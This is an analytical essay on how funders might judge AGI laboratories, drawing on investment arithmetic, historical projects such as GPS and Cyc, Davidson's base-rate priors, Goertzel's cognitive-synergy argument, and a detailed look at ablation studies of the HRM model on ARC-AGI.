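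The newest large example is Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean and three other former Google researchers founded in August 2026. Inc. Russia reports that the company has raised $1.2 billion to build AI agents that propose experiments, run them and use the results to plan the next ones. Dean says in early figures that the agents have completed more than 5,000 automated cycles of improving models and infrastructure, and that on some measures the staff are at least ten times as productive as at their previous employers. But the number of cycles would be just as high if most of them had achieved nothing.

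### What investors may be paying for

An investment reveals less about what the investor believes than it seems to. Suppose that a laboratory valued at $32 billion would be worth $5 trillion if it built superintelligence and nothing if it failed. An investor breaks even if the chance of success is:

32 / 5,000 = 0.64%

Now suppose that after a failure, a larger company would pay $10 billion for the staff and equipment. In billions of dollars, the break-even chance p satisfies:

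5,000p + 10(1 − p) = 32

p ≈ 0.44%

Both payoffs are invented, and years of waiting or later share issues would raise the chance of success needed to justify the investment. Still, an investor could pay the full price while almost certain that the laboratory would fail.

Demand for elite AI researchers helps explain the $10 billion. Radical Ventures, which co-led Discovery Loop's funding round, writes that a growing number of investors see these researchers as "an asset class in their own right", partly because the investors expect some protection against losses if a laboratory fails. Leonis Capital compares the pricing of these companies to an auction of researchers leaving large firms. The bids depend on who the founders are, who else will join and how keen other investors seem. Because investors respond partly to each other's interest, a valuation can double without anyone learning anything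 new about the research.

Suppliers have another motive. NVIDIA makes the chips that SSI will use, so part of its investment may come back as sales. Alphabet backed SSI in 2025, in the same week that its cloud business announced a deal to sell the company chips, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. That article also names NVIDIA as a backer, so NVIDIA already had a financial interest in SSI when it examined the research in 2026. Its judgment would be stronger evidence if it had nothing to sell, but it is still probably the best outside evidence for SSI, because few other companies are as well placed to assess the work.

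### Track records

Sutskever helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom, as well as the GPT models and OpenAI's first reasoning model. Someone who has picked the right direction several times deserves more attention than someone who never has. But nearly all of these laboratories have founders with outstanding records, and the founders disagree. LeCun's achievements are also exceptional, yet in 2020 he dismissed the language models that Sutskever was helping to build. Both are famous enough to get a hearing, but we can't tell from their fame which of them is right about what to build next.

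Teams also lose members. Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati co-founded, raised $2 billion before it had a product. It has since lost three of its founders to larger companies (Low, 2026). Investors who backed the company because of those three lost much of their reason for doing so.

The backers' record is also worth checking. Rothschild & Co describes a ranking, built from more than 230,000 investments over 30 years, in which 5% of venture capitalists had made about 90% of the industry's profits. Money from a top investor may therefore count for more than money from an average one, but the gap in profits overstates the difference in skill. Some of it must be luck, since a single enormous success can put a fund at the top. Profit is also a loose measure of scientific judgment, because an investor can sell at a high price before anyone knows whether the research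 worked.

Some forecasters who study these companies are less impressed than the investors. FutureSearch examined six, including SSI, AMI and Discovery Loop, and concluded that three of them were not on track to reach the frontier of AI until the mid to late 2030s. The venture capitalist Ashu Garg, whom Low quotes, expects the vast majority of these companies to end up only slightly better than existing alternatives.

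### What a funder can check in a plan

Biotechnology investors also fund years of research before there is anything to sell. According to 新浪科技, though, they can reprice a company after each stage a drug has to pass: preclinical studies, three phases of clinical trials and a regulator's review. Nobody imposes such stages on an AGI laboratory, so it has to set its own.

A good plan starts with named open problems. For each one, the team should explain why the final system needs a solution and what work could go ahead without one. A rival expert can then judge whether solving them all would produce the system. SSI's public statement refers to "revolutionary engineering and scientific breakthroughs" but does not name any. An entry such as "achieve human-level generalisation" would be little better, because it only restates the goal.

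Milestones need dates, budgets and results that a failed design would be unlikely to produce. For example, a laboratory with AMI's aim could promise that by the end of 2028 its model's error in predicting what happens to objects in unfamiliar household videos will be half that of a language model trained at the same cost. An independent tester could film the videos after training finished.

The plan should also state when the team would abandon its design. The same laboratory might agree to do so if two tenfold increases in computation failed to halve the error. Few founders will want to commit to this, and investors who chose the project mainly for its founders may not ask them to, since a talented team can always try something else. Changing direction may well be wise, but the funder's confidence in the old design should not carry over to the new one.

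Published failures are perhaps the most informative sign, because a team has something to lose by publishing them. They let outsiders count the attempts behind each success, and three good results out of four mean much more than three out of forty. They also help competitors, which is a fair reason for a laboratory to keep them private. A secretive team could instead register every important experiment, not only its largest training runs, with an outside evaluator in advance and let the evaluator publish the success rate. NVIDIA's access to SSI's research could have served a similar purpose, but NVIDIA did not explain in its announcement what it had examined or what would have led it to decline.

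## Judging by the record of earlier projects

A funder can judge an AGI project by starting from the base rate, which is how often earlier projects with the same aim succeeded. Most drugs that enter clinical trials, for example, never reach the market. An investor who knows this starts with a low estimate of a new drug's chance of success and raises it only if the evidence for that drug is good.

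Since the 1950s many people have said their work would lead to general intelligence, and nearly all fell short. They included some of the best researchers of their time, and most had impressive early results. Able people found their arguments convincing and were wrong, so a judge who finds a new team's arguments convincing has only weak grounds for trusting them. A team can also choose which plans, scores and demonstrations to show, but it can't change the record of earlier projects. A judge can check that record without a theory of intelligence or access to the new team's system.

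### The General Problem Solver

In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program meant to solve many kinds of problem with one method. Newell later described it as "an attempt to create a general intelligent system" (Laird and Rosenbloom, *In Pursuit of Mind*, 1992).

GPS compared its current situation with its goal and chose the action that would most reduce the difference. If something prevented that action, GPS treated the obstacle as a new problem. Laird and Rosenbloom give the example of a person in Pittsburgh who wants to reach an office in California. The main difference is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, so the person chooses to fly. But they are not at the airport and have no ticket, so they have to solve those problems first.

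The team hoped to do much more than solve puzzles. In a 1957 speech written with Newell, Simon said that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs.

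The General Problem Solver (GPS) took few resources compared with later projects, since three people did most of the early work. It solved the puzzle of getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river, along with others of similar difficulty, but never got far beyond well-defined puzzles. Its ideas outlasted the program and shaped later planning software and Newell's Soar.

There were early warning signs. Simon admitted in the speech that very few programs of this kind had succeeded so far. In 1962 Newell wrote that most of the problems in organising GPS and its sister programs remained unsolved, as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). Dreyfus also discussed the team's earlier program, the Logic Theorist, which had used rules of thumb to prove 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic textbook. The logician Hao Wang's program proved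 all 52 in under five minutes without such rules, so the Logic Theorist's success was weak evidence for the idea behind it, which GPS shared.

The programmer's role should have worried a careful judge most. For every new problem, a person had to tell the General Problem Solver (GPS) which facts mattered and which actions were possible. Deciding that is a large part of solving an unfamiliar problem, so much of the program's generality came from the programmer.

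### Two government projects of the 1980s

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. Its planners wanted computers that could reason from stored knowledge and eventually hold conversations, translate and interpret pictures. They chose logic programming, in which a person writes down facts and rules and the machine draws the conclusions. They also set out to build special parallel hardware to run it. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

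The engineers did build the hardware. The IPSJ Computer Museum lists five models of their "parallel inference machine", one with 512 processors. But the machines could not compete commercially. Tick (1992) writes in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that one could criticise the project for naively trying to leapfrog ordinary microprocessors, which got faster every year.

A judge could have checked this in 1982 with simple arithmetic. Suppose that the special hardware begins with a tenfold advantage in speed and that ordinary chips double in speed every two years. Unless the engineers keep redesigning their machine, its advantage will last:

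log₂(10) × 2 ≈ 6.6 years

The project was due to take ten years. Even with faster inference, the machines would also have had too little knowledge to reason about, because someone still had to write it down.

Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* calls the result a disastrous failure. Tick, who had worked at the project's institute, disagrees because the project trained a generation of computer scientists and got rival companies and universities talking to each other. Watkins, drawing on a 1992 newspaper report, says that hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers benefited. Tick may well be right about the value of the training, but it is not evidence that the design led to machine intelligence.

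The US military research agency DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* estimates that the initiative spent about $100 million a year until 1993 on what people would now call AGI. DARPA planned to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason, and to demonstrate them in a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles.

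DARPA's plan named problems, milestones and dates, so it would have passed many of the checks a funder might apply. But many of the milestones depended on discoveries that had not yet been made. The vehicle, for example, needed rule-based software that ran roughly a hundred times faster than existing programs, and machine vision that nobody knew how to achieve. The clearest warning in the documents was that DARPA had scheduled these discoveries as if they were routine work. The vehicle could eventually follow roads, but it had trouble when light and shadow changed, and DARPA cut back the AI work in the late 1980s. Some of the agency's AI research was still useful, including a planning program that helped the US military move supplies during the 1991 Gulf War.

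### Cyc

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at a consortium of American companies in Texas, which had formed partly in response to the Japanese project. He thought that AI programs broke down outside their specialities because they lacked common sense, such as the knowledge that a person cannot be in two places at once. He planned for his team to spend about a decade writing such knowledge into Cyc by hand, in a logical language. He expected that Cyc would then know enough to learn most of the rest by reading.

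This was an unusually good claim because it named a system, a method, an approximate date and a result that outsiders could recognise, but the result did not arrive. In 1994 the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited with a list of everyday questions and found that Cyc was far from able to answer them. Lenat's staff carried on, and won some commercial and government customers for Cyc. Yuxi Liu, who published a history of the project in 2025, estimates that Cyc eventually contained about 30 million statements and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work.

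The rising number of statements in Cyc mainly measured how hard the staff were working, though it could look like progress. A better measure would have been the share of new knowledge that Cyc acquired without them. If that share was still small after ten years, anyone judging the project by Lenat's own plan had good reason to stop expecting the later stages to work.

### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, with the stated aim of building AGI. Many researchers did not take this seriously. Legg later recalled that people who talked about AGI at the time seemed eccentric at best. Anyone judging by the success rate of earlier AGI projects would have had little reason to disagree with those researchers.

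In December 2013 DeepMind described a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen images and the score. It beat earlier methods on six of the games and an expert human player on three. Google bought DeepMind within weeks, reportedly for at least $500 million. The company's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins.

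The Atari program used the same network design and settings for all seven games, and nobody told it their rules. GPS and Cyc needed people to do much of the work for each new problem or subject. The amount of human work a new task requires therefore looks like a useful sign, but such signs are easy to find once the outcomes are known, and five projects are too few to test this one. DeepMind also had features that critics might have treated as warnings, including an enormous aim, no product and results only on games.

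DeepMind's success with AlphaFold does not show that its Atari program was on a path to AGI, because AlphaFold was a separate system that specialists designed for a single scientific problem. A funder who rejected DeepMind in 2010 because AGI was unlikely within ten years would have been right about AGI but missed an exceptionally good investment.

### What a survey of projects counts

Five famous cases cannot provide a base rate, because people remember projects that were large, expensive or successful. In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) tried to find every active AGI project. They searched academic papers, company databases, code repositories and the web, and found 72 projects across 37 countries. DeepMind, OpenAI, Cyc and NARS were among them.

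Their rules show how many decisions such a count requires. They counted a project as active if it had published any visible update in the previous three years, even if the update showed no progress or the team had since disbanded. They left out projects whose teams said they were working on AGI but showed no other sign of it. They also left out deep learning work unless the team explicitly aimed at AGI, because there was too much of it to survey and it would have dominated the results.

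Counting only projects that announce AGI as their goal leaves out some of the most important work. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design later used in the GPT series, in a paper on machine translation. They were not trying to build AGI, so the count would leave out their work. The base rate for projects that announce the goal could therefore differ from the base rate for projects that contribute most to reaching it.

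The total also depends on how thoroughly people search. An earlier survey found 45 projects active in 2017. Using better search methods, Fitzgerald and colleagues found 70 for the same year, and they regard their numbers as a lower bound. Of those 70 projects, 57 were still active in 2020, so it would be premature to count them all as failures. Treating them as equals would also be misleading, because the largest projects had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest. Fitzgerald and colleagues did not try to judge which projects were capable of building AGI.

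Finally, a survey of active projects excludes those that have ended, such as GPS, the Fifth Generation project and the Strategic Computing Initiative. To calculate how often AGI projects fail, someone would need to follow every project from its founding, and nobody has a complete list going back to 1956.

### From a record of failures to a probability

Even with a complete list, a judge would have to turn a long run of failures into a probability. Dividing successes by attempts gives zero, which would mean that the next project cannot possibly succeed. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, uses a rule that avoids this. In its simplest form:

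chance on the next trial = 1 / (n + 1/p)

- n is the number of trials that have failed.
- p is the chance that the judge would have given the first trial, before seeing any results.

To see why the rule works, suppose that p is 1/100. The judge begins as if they had already watched 100 imaginary trials, one of which succeeded. If 70 real trials then fail, the judge has 170 trials in total and still only one success:

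1 / (70 + 100) = 1/170 ≈ 0.6%

The 70 failures cut the estimate only from 1% to 0.6%, because a judge who already thought success unlikely learns little from failure. The table shows the estimated chance that the next trial succeeds, for different starting estimates.

| First-trial chance, p | After 10 failures | After 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| 1/20 | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 1/100 | 0.9% | 0.6% |
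| 1/300 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

After 70 failed trials, the estimates differ by a factor of about 15, depending on the starting chance of success, p. Setting p to 1/2 gives Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. Davidson rejects that value for AGI because it implies a 91% chance of success within the first ten trials, and ambitious research rarely succeeds that quickly. For one-year trials, Davidson prefers a value between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as the central estimate.

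The full rule divides n by v, which represents how firmly the judge holds the starting estimate. With v = 1, it reduces to the version above. With v = 0.5, each failure counts double, and the 0.6% in the example becomes about 0.4%. Davidson considers values from 0.5 to 1 reasonable and finds that p affects the result much more.

### What counts as a trial

The main version of Davidson's model treats each calendar year as a trial, starting with the Dartmouth project in 1956. Davidson never treats a project as a trial. For someone who does not accept that AGI has already arrived, 70 years have now passed without it, so p = 1/100 again gives 0.6%. This is the chance that anyone builds AGI next year, whereas if the 70 trials are projects, 0.6% is the chance that one particular new project succeeds.

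The two readings can lead to very different decisions. Under the project version, the chance that at least one of the next 70 projects succeeds is:

1 − 169/239 ≈ 29%

A funder could reasonably turn down every one of those projects while a government prepares for one of them to succeed.

Some changes to the definition of a trial should not affect the forecast. Suppose each project lasts ten years and the judge counts project-years instead of projects, so that 70 failures become 700. If the judge keeps 1/100 as the chance for the first year, a new ten-year project gets a 1.2% chance, twice the previous figure. But the original 1% was for a whole project. The first year should get only about 1/991, which brings the chance for a ten-year project back to 0.6%. Davidson chooses p so that switching from years to months does not change the forecast.

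Other changes reflect disagreement about what drives progress. Davidson also defines a trial as a given percentage increase in the total amount of AI research, or in the computation used to develop the largest systems. Both were growing quickly, so the years ahead would contain many more trials than usual. In 2021, Davidson's central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were 4% when trials were defined by calendar years, 8% by research effort and 15% by computation. For the 15% estimate, Davidson also gave half the weight to a later starting date, around when matching the brain's computing power first became affordable.

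### Choosing the reference class

Choosing p requires a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one. Davidson uses several. One contains 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that scientific fields set out to achieve, which took a median of 75 years. This suggests an annual chance of between 1/300 and 1/50, where the lower figure is meant to allow for the failed fields that the list leaves out. Another contains notable mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians have solved at a rate of about 1/170 a year. The conjectures provide the best data, but Davidson considers them the least informative class because solving one is not much like building AGI.

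How promising a single company looks also depends on which earlier projects it is compared with. Safe Superintelligence's chances look poor if it is grouped with all the projects that have aimed at AGI, but much better if it is grouped only with laboratories whose founders had made major discoveries in deep learning. There are few such laboratories, and most are too young to have a record. In general, a narrower group resembles the project more closely but contains fewer cases. With enough effort, a supporter or a critic can usually find a group that gives the answer they want.

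People can disagree even about which past projects were attempts at AGI. The Fifth Generation planners wanted machines that could reason and converse, but they did not promise to match people at every thinking task, so a judge could fairly leave their project off the list of failed attempts. A judge can limit this discretion by writing down what counts as an attempt and as a success before counting either, and then reporting the base rate for several reference classes. The choice of class hardly matters to a funder if they all give less than 1%, but if they range from 0.1% to 10%, the base rate cannot decide the question.

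### Whether the old record still applies

The main objection to judging by earlier projects is that today's are too different. Laird and Rosenbloom describe how Newell's team abandoned the programming language they liked best because their computers could hold only 4,000 words in memory. Today's laboratories train models in enormous data centres, and those models do much of what earlier teams promised, such as translating, holding conversations and interpreting pictures. On this view, the failure of GPS is barely relevant to a modern AI laboratory.

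A sceptic can reply that every generation has had much more computing power than the one before and has thought this made its own attempt different. Simon already believed in 1957 that thinking machines existed. The Fifth Generation engineers could have correctly said that GPS ran on primitive computers and dismissed it for that reason. Many of the old promises also came true decades late and through other people's designs. Conversable Economist notes that Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, 40 years after Simon's speech. Its strength came mostly from searching huge numbers of moves.

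This is a convincing reply to the point about computation. Even if a judge fully accepts the objection and discards all 70 failures, Davidson's rule only raises the chance from 0.6% to the original 1%, so discarding the old record is not a reason to expect success. To reach even odds, a project that starts at 0.6% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 169, compared with 99 for one that starts at 1%. In either case, almost all of the increase has to come from evidence about the project itself.

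The reply is much weaker against evidence of what current systems can do. According to Dreyfus, Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. By late 2026, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on software tasks, and AI was solving open problems in mathematics. The same general-purpose models can also draft reports, translate and learn unfamiliar games. None of the four failed projects produced anything close to this range of abilities, so we can learn little from their failures about how far a system that has it can go. Davidson acknowledges deliberately leaving such evidence out of his model, and some people will consider it the most important evidence there is.

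The old cases still help show what to look for, such as how much a system depends on people. GPS needed a programmer to frame each problem, and Cyc needed staff to supply its knowledge. Current agents need much less help, but they have done poorly at independent research, so choosing a good problem may still depend on people. If that dependence continues to shrink, the comparison with GPS will become less relevant.

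The base rate should therefore now count for little compared with the direct evidence when judging the leading language-model projects. It should count for much more when judging a new laboratory with a different design and no results. Such a laboratory has far more computing power than Newell did, but so do its competitors, and it cannot cite the achievements of language models as evidence for a design meant to replace them.

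## What early results show about the path a project is on

People who agree about every result a project has produced can still disagree about where it is heading. A new laboratory with no results may have chosen an approach that won't work, or it may have built most of a system that will do nothing useful until the last parts are in place. A striking result may be progress toward AGI, but it may also solve a problem that has little to do with AGI.

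### When a half-built system does almost nothing

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel leads OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI from several kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) gave a reason why such a project might go years with little to show. They had noticed that researchers could not agree on a test for being, say, halfway to AGI. Whenever someone proposed one, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar house, some researchers thought only a system well on its way to AGI could pass it, while others thought a narrow program probably could.

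They explain this by pointing out that a small change in how a complex system is built can transform how the whole system behaves. They call a property "tricky" if it depends on such details, and suggest that general intelligence is tricky for any system with limited computing power.

The main reason they give is cognitive synergy, the idea that AGI depends on several parts helping one another. In their simplified example, a system reaches human level with all ten of the parts it needs, is badly impaired with eight, and may hardly be able to do anything with six or seven. They do not think every design needs the same ten parts, and another might need seven and be nearly useless with five.

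Synergy alone would not make progress impossible to measure, because a half-built system might do badly and still do better than everything else. So the argument needs a stronger assumption, which Goertzel and Wigmore call tricky cognitive synergy. They suppose that for any given task, someone can build a program that is much simpler than any six of the ten parts and does the task much better than those six. They find this plausible because a part that must work with nine others needs more flexibility than a part that works alone. In OpenCog, fitting a process into the whole took more work than building a similar process to run alone.

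With invented scores on a reading test, the situation would look like this:

| System | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Narrow program written for the test | 60 |
| AGI design with 6 of its 10 parts | 5 |
| AGI design with 8 of its 10 parts | 20 |
| AGI design with all 10 parts | 95 |

A funder who ranked projects by score would back the narrow program until the AGI design was almost finished. Goertzel and Wigmore conclude that AGI developers should not worry much about producing compelling results along the way, though they acknowledge that they have proved nothing.

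Their conclusion covers any test, but the assumption is about one task at a time, and the narrow program that wins at reading is different from the one that makes coffee. In a mailing-list reply that Goertzel quotes under the post, Russell Wallace proposed a compound test of many different tasks, on which no single narrow program would do well. Goertzel answered a similar suggestion by saying that the ranking would depend on how much weight each task had. A better answer is that a half-built system that can hardly do anything will score close to zero on every task, so a compound test would exclude the narrow programs without showing whether the half-built system was any good.

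Synergy is the weaker part of the argument. Goertzel and Wigmore say that two-thirds of a human brain may not be much use. But surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one of a child's cerebral hemispheres to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children later walk, talk and attend school. The human brain also evolved through a long series of simpler brains, each of which had to keep its owner alive. Goertzel could reply that a young brain reorganises itself after surgery, and that a mouse has a complete small mind rather than a fraction of a human one. Both replies are fair, but the claim about ten parts is still a guess about one kind of design.

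### Whether the argument excuses any failure

But any failing project could make the same argument. When Vaughan Pratt found in 1994 that Cyc could not answer everyday questions, Douglas Lenat could have replied that Cyc had only seven of the ten parts it needed. Goertzel and Wigmore anticipate this objection. They deny that they want to avoid testing and say they would celebrate if someone found a good measure of partial progress. There is no reason to doubt their sincerity, but a funder has to evaluate the argument no matter who makes it.

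The argument also protects a project less than it seems to. Suppose that 1 project in 100 is on a path to AGI. Because of synergy, 95% of those projects show nothing for ten years, and 90% of all the others show nothing either. After ten years without results, a project's chance of being on a path is:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90 × 99) ≈ 1.1%

Without early results, the project's chance of producing AGI is still about 1%. Every other project without results has the same chance, so a funder has no reason to choose this one over them.

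A team that believes in synergy can test for it on a small scale. If one part alone solves 10 problems in 100 and another solves 8 different ones, together they should solve about 18 if their abilities simply add up. If they solve 40, that is evidence of synergy. Ten parts make 45 pairs, so a team could collect this evidence long before it had a finished system. If no pair did better than the sum, a supporter could still say that synergy appears only when all ten parts are present, but a funder would then have to pay for the whole project before seeing any evidence of it.

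OpenCog has had more than 15 years to develop since the argument appeared. Its developers used it in some of the conversation software for Sophia, a humanlike robot, and to control characters in virtual worlds. In 2017 Goertzel founded SingularityNET, which raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens and went on to support the work. The team later decided to rebuild the system as OpenCog Hyperon, with a new programming language, partly to make it faster and easier to use. They released an early version in 2024. Neither OpenCog nor Hyperon has come close to matching people across a wide range of tasks.

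This outcome is consistent with Goertzel and Wigmore's theory, but also with the design being wrong. The rebuilding is slight evidence against their theory, because a team with eight good parts out of ten would normally be expected to finish the other two, although better engineering can be a sensible reason to start again. Goertzel also helped draw up the 2012 roadmap, which treats good performance in 25% of the competence areas as interesting progress. If synergy worked as the ten-part example describes, a project could be most of the way to AGI and still fall below that mark.

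### A first success and the rest of the path

The opposite mistake is to read too much into a result. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. The system had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years. Funding collapsed after a committee advising the US government found in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation.

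Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation, used the term "fallacy of the first step" for the assumption that once a machine can do badly what no machine could do before, doing it well only takes further development. Hubert Dreyfus applied the idea to AI as a whole and quoted his brother Stuart's remark that this was like claiming the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the Moon.

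Inferring eventual success from early results fails because it assumes that the remaining difficulties are of the same kind as those the team has already overcome. In the Georgetown demonstration they were not, because the organisers had chosen sentences and vocabulary that removed most of the ambiguity that makes translation hard. Bar-Hillel's example of such ambiguity was "The box was in the pen", in a story about a child looking for a toy box. Translating it requires knowing that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen, and adding more grammar rules would not supply that knowledge.

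It helps to ask what a demonstration left out and whether the method could deal with it. The General Problem Solver, for example, had no way to take over the programmer's share of the work.

Bar-Hillel went further and concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible, but today's language models translate the sentence about the pen correctly. He was right that the 1954 path would not lead to good translation, but wrong that no path would. Every successful path also starts with a first step, so the fallacy is a reason to treat an early success as weak evidence, not as evidence of failure.

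### What steady improvement counts against

The steady improvement of language models since 2018 is a problem for Goertzel and Wigmore's argument. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were clearly partial systems, yet they could already do many tasks to some degree. General models now also outperform most of the specialised programs once written for translation or for answering questions about a text. If these models are on a path to AGI, then at least one path has useful intermediate stages, and a project can no longer claim that AGI research has to look like failure until the end.

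Goertzel could answer that language models still lack some of the necessary parts and will stop short of AGI. One result also fits the stronger assumption of tricky cognitive synergy. In 2025, a tiny program trained for puzzles scored higher on ARC-AGI-1 than several large general-purpose models. But those large models were still useful for other tasks, so the assumption seems to hold for only some tests.

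The models got past obstacles that critics had named beforehand, which is stronger evidence against Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus than steady improvement alone. A monkey that climbs taller and taller trees also improves steadily, but it will not reach the moon. Bar-Hillel said that a program could not use everyday knowledge to choose between meanings. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis thought that GPT-3's failures with simple stories showed a lack of understanding that a larger model would share. Later models handle both kinds of problem. Someone who still calls this a first step needs to name a remaining obstacle and explain why the method cannot get past it. Choosing a good research problem and learning a new trade from little experience are reasonable candidates as of late 2026.

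None of this helps a project with a different design. Its first success has no earlier successes of its own to support it, and what that success can prove depends on why the system succeeded.

### A good score with a doubtful explanation

In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence published HRM, a network with 27 million parameters trained on about 1,000 examples. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a test made of coloured-grid puzzles, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's far larger o3-mini-high. HRM also solved very hard Sudokus and large mazes on which the language models tested scored zero.

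Guan Wang and colleagues attributed the result to the model's resemblance to the brain. HRM has a fast module for details and a slow module for planning. The fast module takes several steps, then the slow module updates once using the fast module's output, and the cycle repeats. In the trained model, the slow module's activity varied along about three times as many dimensions as the fast module's, compared with a ratio of about 2.25 in the mouse cortex. An untrained copy of the model showed no such difference. They noted that this evidence was correlational and left open whether the hierarchy caused the model's success.

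The company was less careful in its press release (Sapient Intelligence, 2025). Its chief executive, Guan Wang (not Pei Wang), said that the model thinks like a person and "will reach, then surpass, human intelligence." This claim of AGI potential depended on the explanation that a brain-like hierarchy had produced the model's score. If that explanation was right, a bigger hierarchy might achieve much more.

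In August 2025 ARC Prize, which organises the ARC-AGI test, published *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. It ran HRM on hidden puzzles, where the model scored 32%, compared with a claimed 41% on public ones. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 the model scored 2%, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress. The drop from 41% to 32% is less damaging than it looks, because the public and hidden puzzles of the first version are not equally difficult, and a model that had merely fitted the public set might have fallen to 10% or below. ARC Prize called the 32% score impressive for such a small model.

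The researchers then looked for its cause by ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of a system at a time and measuring the difference.

| Change to HRM or its training | Result on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Replace both modules with an ordinary transformer of equal size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Let the model revise its answer once instead of never | 13 points higher |
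| Train with up to 8 passes instead of 1 | Score doubles |
| Train only on the worked examples of the 400 test puzzles | 31% instead of 41% |
| Make 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |

The hierarchy contributed little. Even HRM's 5-point lead over the transformer may overstate the hierarchy's effect, because HRM used more computation and nobody had tuned the transformer's settings. Most of the benefit came from an outer loop that feeds the model's answer back in for another attempt, which the paper had described but not presented as the main idea. Training with this loop mattered more than using it during the test. A model trained with 16 passes but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one.

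HRM scored 31% after training on the worked examples of the puzzles it would later face. This was not cheating, because it never trained on the answers to the test questions. But when ARC Prize removed the other 560 puzzles from the training data, the model kept about three-quarters of its score, so it was mostly learning each rule separately and carried over little from one puzzle to another.

HRM also answers each puzzle from only the test grid and an identification number, without the worked examples. It learned during training what to do for each number, so it cannot attempt a puzzle whose number it has not trained on. Sapient's researchers told ARC Prize that an earlier version which read the examples directly had worked well with larger sets of puzzles, but that the numbers worked much better with so little data. Using the numbers may well have been the right engineering choice, but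 for a claim about AGI it matters more than the missing 9 points, because the puzzles are supposed to measure the ability to learn something new from a few examples.

### What later studies found inside the model

Several groups repeated the work on Sudoku. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in a critique also titled *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, found that a single module of the same total size did about as well as the original two. They also let the model stop as soon as it classified its answer as finished, which raised its score on hard puzzles from about 55% to above 90%. They point out that this contradicts ARC Prize's finding that what happens during the test makes little difference. Both findings may be right, since Ge and colleagues had not yet finished testing on ARC puzzles, and Sudoku gives a model many more chances to spoil a correct answer.

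Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM could solve extremely hard Sudokus but fail on one with a single empty cell. On very easy puzzles, it held on to a correct answer only about 75% of the time. On hard ones, its error stayed level for many steps and then fell to zero at once, as if the model had been trying guesses until one fitted. Working from this idea, Ren and Liu gave the model easier training puzzles and more chances to guess, which raised its score from 55.0% to 96.9%. Sapient's co-founder William Chen had said of HRM, "It's not guessing. It's thinking," as quoted by Roytburg (2025) in *Two Gen Zers turned down millions from Elon Musk*.

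In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) confirmed that repeated passes matter. Looped models improved over 16 steps while models without a loop stayed flat, and a looped transformer with one module solved slightly more whole Sudokus than the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) did. They also found that the roles of HRM's two modules vary by task. The slow module held the developing solution in Sudoku, but the fast module held the developing route in mazes.

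In another experiment, Rodrigues and Kang could read facts about a puzzle from the model's internal activity with roughly 90% accuracy. When they deleted the patterns that carried those facts, the model did no worse than when they deleted random patterns. A network can therefore contain something recognisable that plays no part in its answers. The same might be true of a brain-like ratio between two modules, as in the comparison with mice, and measuring the ratio more precisely would not show whether it affects the answers.

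### The Tiny Recursive Model

If the hierarchy was not responsible for HRM's score, a simpler model with the same loop should do as well. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) criticized the HRM paper for having no table of ablations, which made it hard to tell which parts helped. The paper introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has a single network about a quarter of HRM's size and is not justified by appeals to biology. One of its two internal states is the current answer, and the other works like rough notes. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, both higher than HRM's scores.

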